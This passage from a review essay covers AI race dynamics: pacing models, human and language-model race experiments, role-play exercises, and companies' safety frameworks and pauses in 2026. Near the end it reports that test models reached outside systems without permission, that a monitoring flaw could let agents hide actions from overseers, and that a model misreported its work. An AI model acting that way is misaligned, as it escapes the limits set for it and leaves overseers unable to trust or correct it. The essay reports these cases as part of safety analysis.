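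The common rule allows more research than it appears to, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, and 0.06 per cent of that is more than a racing company used at the start. The result therefore depends on computing power growing without interruption for nearly six years while companies barely use it for research. A milder rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most a year lowers the risk only to 47 per cent.

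### Limiting speed or requiring safety work

Gan tests what happens if a government requires safety work without limiting speed. When every company must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, the companies put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the risk is 53.6 per cent. Adding a common limit on speed lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent. With the same limit but only 5 per cent of computing power devoted to safety, the risk is 5.8 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the limit on speed. On this reasoning, the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race.

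The comparison is probably too harsh on safety requirements. Companies in the model gain nothing from serving customers, so when they have to do more safety work, they stop serving customers altogether and keep racing. A real company needs the revenue, so it would have to take at least some of the computing power for safety work from research.

If one of the three companies adopts the 0.06 per cent share alone, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. When three companies are nearly level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize for leadership is more than three times what each company is worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

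The companies would also slow to the common-rule pace if all of them published every capability finding at once, because none could then get ahead. Each company's research would advance everyone's technology, and each would bear the full danger of advancing it. Gan calls this an ideal case. A company that published late would regain a head start, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. Publishing how to build a more capable system also gives away a company's lead, whereas letting an evaluator confirm how capable a system is does not.

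### Where the numbers come from

The 75 per cent is a scenario input, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan takes it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the racing speed by assuming that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to do so. The model can therefore show how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether a contest that strong exists.

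If full-speed development instead carries a 25 per cent risk, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for less than half of the gap on average, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

The calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and the shared hazard would then push companies past the assumed 50 per cent even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, which would be in this range. But those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher than it is overall.

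The calibration also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so few months that shortening the period removes a lot of exposure, and no strength of contest makes it best to put half of computing power into capability research. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens takeoff to a year or less, the companies still race, putting 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research.

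The most important assumption is that safety research makes progress during a delay. If it produced no knowledge, slower development would only add months of exposure, and in the calibration even companies acting together would choose not to slow down. Anyone who thinks safety research can advance only by studying the next, more capable system has good reason to doubt the 69-month figure.

### States with an imperfect view of each other

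Governments often know less about a rival's weapons than companies know about a rival's products. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is decisive. In an example they plot, private knowledge becomes safer once a lead equal to a tenth of full safety precautions gives its holder more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

Cold War cases illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four years later the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast,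 showed publicly that the two countries were close, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months.

South Africa kept its nuclear programme hidden and had built six weapons by 1990. Its rivals didn't know how far behind they were and didn't start programmes of their own in response. These cases are suggestive at best, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model and because building many missiles isn't the same as neglecting safety.

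Doubt about the technology can also slow a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could be built soon, and American spending rose sharply. Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of two states considering superintelligence. In the model, certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a pause sensible under more conditions, because neither state can be sure a sprint would succeed. If they are right, each impressive AI demonstration makes a pause harder to negotiate.

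*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which each state can see how much the other knows and decides in each period whether to deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. Deploying a more capable version makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. The danger is greatest when a laggard is close enough to win by taking a gamble and hostile enough to try. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope of winning, it waits, and the risk is higher once it has caught up. Holding a rival back, for instance by refusing to sell it advanced chips, could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

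The same draft finds that safer technology can increase the total risk. In one example with low hostility, both states deploy the most powerful version they have if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys while one is behind, and they use a less powerful version if they draw level. Engineers who reduced the danger of an attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Gan finds a milder effect among companies, which speed up when safety research becomes more productive and so lose 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

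In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stays at the threshold can advance more quickly. Safety research may therefore reduce what firms lose by holding back or what they risk by being reckless, and whether it encourages restraint depends on which effect is larger.

### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that developers take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden capability makes restraint harder to sustain. These results are compatible because information has different effects with and without an agreement. A developer that chooses its safety level once, with no agreement in place, can only respond to news of a close rival by taking more risk. If developers can keep adjusting, the same news lets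 them see when another has broken an agreed pace, and speed up in response. They keep to the pace because they expect that response, so they cannot police an agreement without information about each other's progress.

Both effects appear in the South African case. Secrecy may have prevented a regional race. But the government also refused international inspection of its reactors, so other countries would have had no good way to check a promise to stop.

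The case for hiding capabilities from rivals is also weaker than the 2013 result suggests, because Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it holds only where a small lead is decisive. The one-time models assume that developers who can't see their rivals' capabilities still have an accurate idea of the range they might face. The US Air Force didn't have one in the late 1950s, and its error made the arms race worse.

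Publishing detailed capability results before rivals have agreed on anything could therefore speed up a close and decisive race. Once they have an agreement, they need the same results promptly, since a delay of even a few months may make cheating worthwhile. An evaluator could try to limit what rivals learn by reporting only whether each company had stayed within the agreed pace. None of these models includes that arrangement, and it might conceal little, because rivals who know where a company started and how fast it is moving can work out roughly where it is.

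## Experiments and simulations of AI races

In most of the models described so far, developers work out which option benefits them most and choose it. People don't reliably behave that way, so researchers have also had volunteers, and more recently AI systems, play games with the same kinds of choice.

### A race for a £2 prize

The experiment closest to the race models is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them at random. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The main analysis included the 338 players who remained after timeouts, dropouts and failed comprehension tests.

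In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last one. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

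A winner who had played Unsafe also risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Under the stopping rule a race has an expected length of nine rounds, and the races actually played averaged about 9.6. With the experiment's payoffs, a nine-round race brings a player these average earnings in points:

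| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, players stand to lose a lot if both are careless, but one player can still win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move if the rival doesn't respond. That move carries only a 10 per cent risk, even in the most dangerous group. Raising the maximum risk therefore does little to remove the biggest temptation in the game.

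Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference between the groups may be a response to risk, but they also took part at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in play is not statistically significant in regressions that allow for nationality, age and sex.

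### Responding to a rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than confirmed predictions, because researchers who check enough possible patterns will usually find one by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.61, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe move by about 1.8 and would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. That estimate is for players who had just played Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. In another regression, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. The smaller figure isn't necessarily better, because players were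 paired at random and a pair's general level may come partly from the two players copying each other.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the regression includes the player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.11) if it doesn't. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate has the opposite sign, with leaders slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

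The rules also give a trailing player a good reason to play Unsafe that is unrelated to fear of losing. Only winners and tied players face a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payoff for Unsafe moves without risking one. A real company in second place could still be harmed by its own accidents.

The paper suggests that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. Its experiment can't establish this, because every player had a rival and the competition was the same in every group. A group of players developing alone would have provided a comparison.

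The game also left out the shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players couldn't talk or make agreements, and they could punish a rival only by playing Unsafe themselves. But they could see their rival's last move, earnings, position and accumulated risk, so they didn't have to worry about hidden progress.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported how AI language models played this game. The main comparison covers seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier" loosely, since five of the seven are small, cheap models. Each model played both companies in a race.

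Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 per cent. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and between 73 and 83 for the Gemini models.

The policies behind these averages differed widely. GPT-5-nano played Safe most of the time whatever the risk, while the Gemini models played Safe more often as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the best policy for two identical players who can count on each other to do the same. People varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, they found human players in all eleven, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

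The models also differed in what they responded to. For people and for Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice. For GPT-5-nano it was position in the race, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

Pham and colleagues then had the two OpenAI models play races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as competitors were added. Formal models differ on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, and these results can't settle the question, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs also changed with group size.

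It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17 per cent. The larger models may well do better, but the paper doesn't report the same test for them.

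### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Economists have studied shared disasters for longer in experiments on climate change, where players can usually make promises. The players contribute money to a common fund, and if the total falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a large loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups almost always cooperate when they know the threshold. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapses.

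Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would fail once uncertainty passed a "dividing line", and tested this prediction. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each group had ten players, who could each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a target and pledged an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

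The group could buy only 100 cheap chips, so it needed expensive ones to be safe. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is one chip short, the player who buys the last chip spends €1 and saves €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one in a hundred. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip itself pays the buyer €0.05, so buying it for €1 loses money. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, twice its price.

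The same calculation for each version of the experiment gives the third column below.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% | €15.05, if it completes the total |
| 145 to 155 | 40% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | €0.20 |

Groups succeeded only where the chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. Buyers break even when the range is about 16 chips wide, which falls between the two narrowest ranges tested. With only ten groups in each version, the percentages are rough, but the pattern is consistent with the incentives.

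Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help groups that were initially uncertain about the threshold for avoiding disaster. At an Australian university, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 didn't help, but a range of $108 to $132 led players to contribute more and made disaster less common, though not reliably.

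Promises helped in some of the earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review. In one, the software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left the second three richer. Groups that could then exchange non-binding pledges avoided disaster much more often, because the richer players offered to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. But these groups knew the threshold, the total they had to pay to avoid disaster. When players are unsure of it, they tend to pledge too little to meet the total they proposed for the group, and then pay less than they pledged.

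Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies these findings to AI companies, which disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. The comparison is a good one, but Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, while Barrett and Dannenberg found this only for the location. This difference matters for AI because developers who were very unsure how bad a disaster would be could still cooperate if they knew which capability would cause it.

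The size of the loss still matters. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the break-even range in the chip game would be about 158 wide, and even the most uncertain groups would have reason to keep buying. Developers who believed that an AI disaster would kill them might hold back without knowing exactly where the danger begins. The chip game also has no prize for finishing first. Such a prize would give developers another reason to spend less on safety, so the experiments probably understate how hard cooperation would be in a race.

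### Role-played races between states and companies

Unlike these games, Intelligence Rising lets players sign an agreement and break it in secret. It's a tabletop exercise, designed mainly for teaching, in which two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. The teams race towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which it makes up itself, and divides up its AI research effort, either openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

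*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Four were for AI companies, seven for think tanks or other non-profit groups, and most of the rest for students and trainees. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

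Certain events kept recurring:

- Companies raced almost every time research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments and often neglected it in their own work.
- Teams stole from one another. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games.
- Players deceived their partners. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI until safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.
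- Companies sided with their home governments, and the side that was losing often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.
- Negotiations near the end produced hasty agreements, which players often broke in the closing minutes.

Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between competitors. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the outcome usually depended on a dice roll that determined whether the AI was safe.

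Some of this comes from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. The format may also have contributed to late betrayals, because a player who breaks a promise near the end of a session has little retaliation to fear, whereas real governments have to keep dealing with each other.

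The evidence is also thin for a project of this size. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it, decided what players' actions achieved and then wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly describes outcomes as "common" or "often" seen without counting them. The games are therefore much better evidence that a certain kind of failure is possible than of how likely it is. They are still useful because most of the formal models leave out theft, sabotage and military attack. After running the games, the facilitators became much more worried that fear of losing an AI race could start a war.

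### How well players stand in for boards and ministries

A Prolific player had two minutes to make each decision, alone, for a prize of £2, whereas a company board has lawyers, investors and staff who may resign in protest, and it could gain or lose billions. A bigger prize makes cutting corners more tempting, while regulators and a reputation to protect make it less so. The 56 per cent rate of Unsafe play is therefore no guide to how often real companies cut corners. The habit of matching a rival's behaviour is more likely to carry over, since people also do this in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out.

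The threshold results are more likely to apply elsewhere, because a simple calculation of incentives predicts them. There's no obvious reason to expect a ministry or a board facing similar incentives to do better than a group of students. It might do worse, because it has to guess the payoffs, which the students know exactly.

The people who play Intelligence Rising know far more about AI than most volunteers, but they are still playing roles. The breakdown of participating groups has no category for government bodies, although it lists three games under "other". Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. About half of the games took place in Britain and only one in Asia, so the way they portray Chinese leaders is especially open to doubt.

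Language models are the poorest substitutes for real decision-makers. Pham and colleagues gave some models a one-line description of their company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from most cautious to boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. A researcher could therefore get nearly any result from a simulated board by changing how the prompt describes it. The models' choices are more relevant to how AI agents might act if a company let them make such decisions, but those actions would also depend heavily on the agents' instructions.

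## What companies' safety rules and conduct show

In the race experiment, people tended to play Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Several frontier developers' safety frameworks include a clause that would let them respond in much the same way if a competitor went ahead without comparable safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

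### What a company may do if a rival is careless

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area such as cyberattacks if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

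OpenAI can study a product that a rival has released, but it can rarely confirm anything about a model the rival has not released. In practice, the clause may therefore apply only to releases. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's post announcing the new version, mentions only releases.

Once one company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second such model probably adds less danger than the first, so the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as more companies relax their safeguards. OpenAI must still keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival, but they could be only slightly stronger. The result would then be nearly the same as in Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer sets the level for everyone.

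Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The special conditions don't apply to that judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could therefore act on a forecast, whereas OpenAI needs confirmation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to propose the change, and the board would have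 to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's conduct.

Mengesha credits this footnote with being open and conditional, but objects that it relaxes a commitment without reducing the risk. Mengesha also suggests that companies resist precise triggers because such triggers limit managers' discretion, and because vagueness helps a company bargain with regulators and competitors.

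Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes, so a capability that people could already get elsewhere, including from a rival's model, might not count.

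### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, the main text of Anthropic's policy required the company to pause training of certain models if it could not provide the standard of security against theft that an existing model needed. The pause applied to any model that was equally or more capable. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to delete the existing model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The original policy had also required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" whenever capability outran safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

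On 24 February Anthropic dropped this promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

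The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The gap is wider for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a leading state could steal it and cause a catastrophe. It promises to do ambitious security research, monitor its own development work closely and have its reports reviewed by outsiders, but it does not guarantee that these steps will meet the recommendation.

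Anthropic still commits to delay its work in some situations, all of which depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
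| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell how careful it is | No commitment to delay |

The last case, which the policy doesn't include, covers any situation the others don't. It is the one that most worries people who write about AI races.

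In stag hunt terms, Anthropic promises to be careful if it has good evidence that everyone else is. This is a sensible strategy, but the promise no longer binds Anthropic if even one rival is careless or if Anthropic lacks information about its rivals. The company admits that it will often know too little to tell whether they are all careful. Secrecy therefore makes Anthropic less likely to delay. Secrecy has the opposite effect under OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards only if it has proof that a rival has been careless.

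In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on equivalent promises from others, it could have said so. The critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The May 2025 footnote weakens this complaint a little, since Anthropic had already reserved a right to relax the policy. But it could use that right only if a rival became dangerous, and it removed the promise to pause when, by its own account, no rival had yet created the situation it feared.

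Version 3.0 also added checks for cases where Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic must then describe how its rivals compare and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report that contains it. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on releases and informed the board and the Trust. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model, so the timing of this approval could matter a good deal.

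The company has revised the policy four more times. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, which falls well short of a commitment. This version also contains a new definition of "highly capable", the term on which the promises to delay depend. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looked likely to accelerate further.

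The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define. This explanation is believable, but the company both writes the definition and decides whether its models meet it.

### Shortened tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

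Other complaints that year concerned missing or late safety reports. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available. The company said that the first release had been experimental and that it had already done safety testing. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report and published one in August. An adviser to xAI denied claims that the company had not tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

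Companies also narrowed what they tested for or protected against. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, according to Fortune. OpenAI said persuasion needs society-wide solutions and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its higher security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic says the weapons risk in question comes mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee.

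A different kind of lapse occurred in 2026. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still planning the revision on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards in the meantime, so it lapsed more in updating its rules than in taking precautions.

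These cases can't prove that racing explains all this. A company that releases small updates more often needs less time to test each one, and OpenAI's automation may have saved time without making its tests worse. The Financial Times's sources spoke about motive, and their accounts deserve some weight, but they were anonymous, and testers don't necessarily know why executives set a deadline.

The timing of companies' decisions also does little to show whether rivalry caused them. Several companies now release models so often that almost any decision falls close to a rival's launch. President Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order also weakened oversight in the same period, which could lead to the same shortcuts as stronger competition. There is also no frontier developer without competitors to compare with, and the race experiment lacked the same comparison.

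Companies' accounts of their own motives are useful but suspect, because "our rivals leave us no choice" is about the most flattering reason a company can give for relaxing a promise. Anthropic's change of February 2026 is still the strongest evidence here, because the company put its reason in writing and its new commitments depend on rivals just as that reason would suggest. So expectations about competitors probably did change a safety rule. The policy doesn't show whether Anthropic then did less safety work than it otherwise would have. Researchers could learn more if companies published the dates on which testing of each model began and ended, along with any objections from the testers.

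### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

During the same months, companies also showed some costly restraint. Anthropic paused some of its training environments in 2026 and Meta delayed a release, but OpenAI's case is the most useful because the company disclosed dates and some of the costs.

In July, test versions of OpenAI's models gained access to outside systems without permission. The company then stopped many research tasks that let its most advanced models run code or use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the largest planned training run was still on hold. A second incident in September led to another stop.

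| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July and August | Stopped many research tasks, then paused some training for two weeks |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models |
| Late September | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, to a few vetted customers |
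| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI kept competing despite the pauses. Between them, it released GPT-6 Astra and claimed to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The September pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Before restarting, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found flaws, which the company says it fixed.

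Outsiders did some of the checking. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training.

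*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done.

### What the restraint cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did say that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. With a fixed supply of computing power, this would reduce that work by a sixth, since work that previously took 100 units would now take 120. After about 12 weeks, the lost work would equal that from a complete two-week stop. The permanent safeguards may therefore reduce research more than the pauses that drew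 the headlines, unless OpenAI buys more chips to make up the difference.

The commercial loss is harder to find. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due, depending on the planned October release date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but it doesn't suggest that the company had become uncompetitive.

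Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Bloomberg doesn't link the postponement to the pauses.

By late November OpenAI was training and releasing models again, under tighter rules. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. According to IT之家's report on the paper, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and accepts that this slows releases. The company can also stop a research task from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI and Anthropic had both said by then that it would make sense to pace development, but neither had agreed to a common rule on speed.

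A company risks little by stopping for a few weeks if no rival can overtake it in that time. Gan and other modellers ask whether it would accept a slower pace for years, and the 2026 pauses were too short to test that. The pauses also followed incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI. They are good evidence that a leading developer will stop when its own systems are visibly out of control, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because of dangers nobody has yet seen.

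### Outside scores for safety practices

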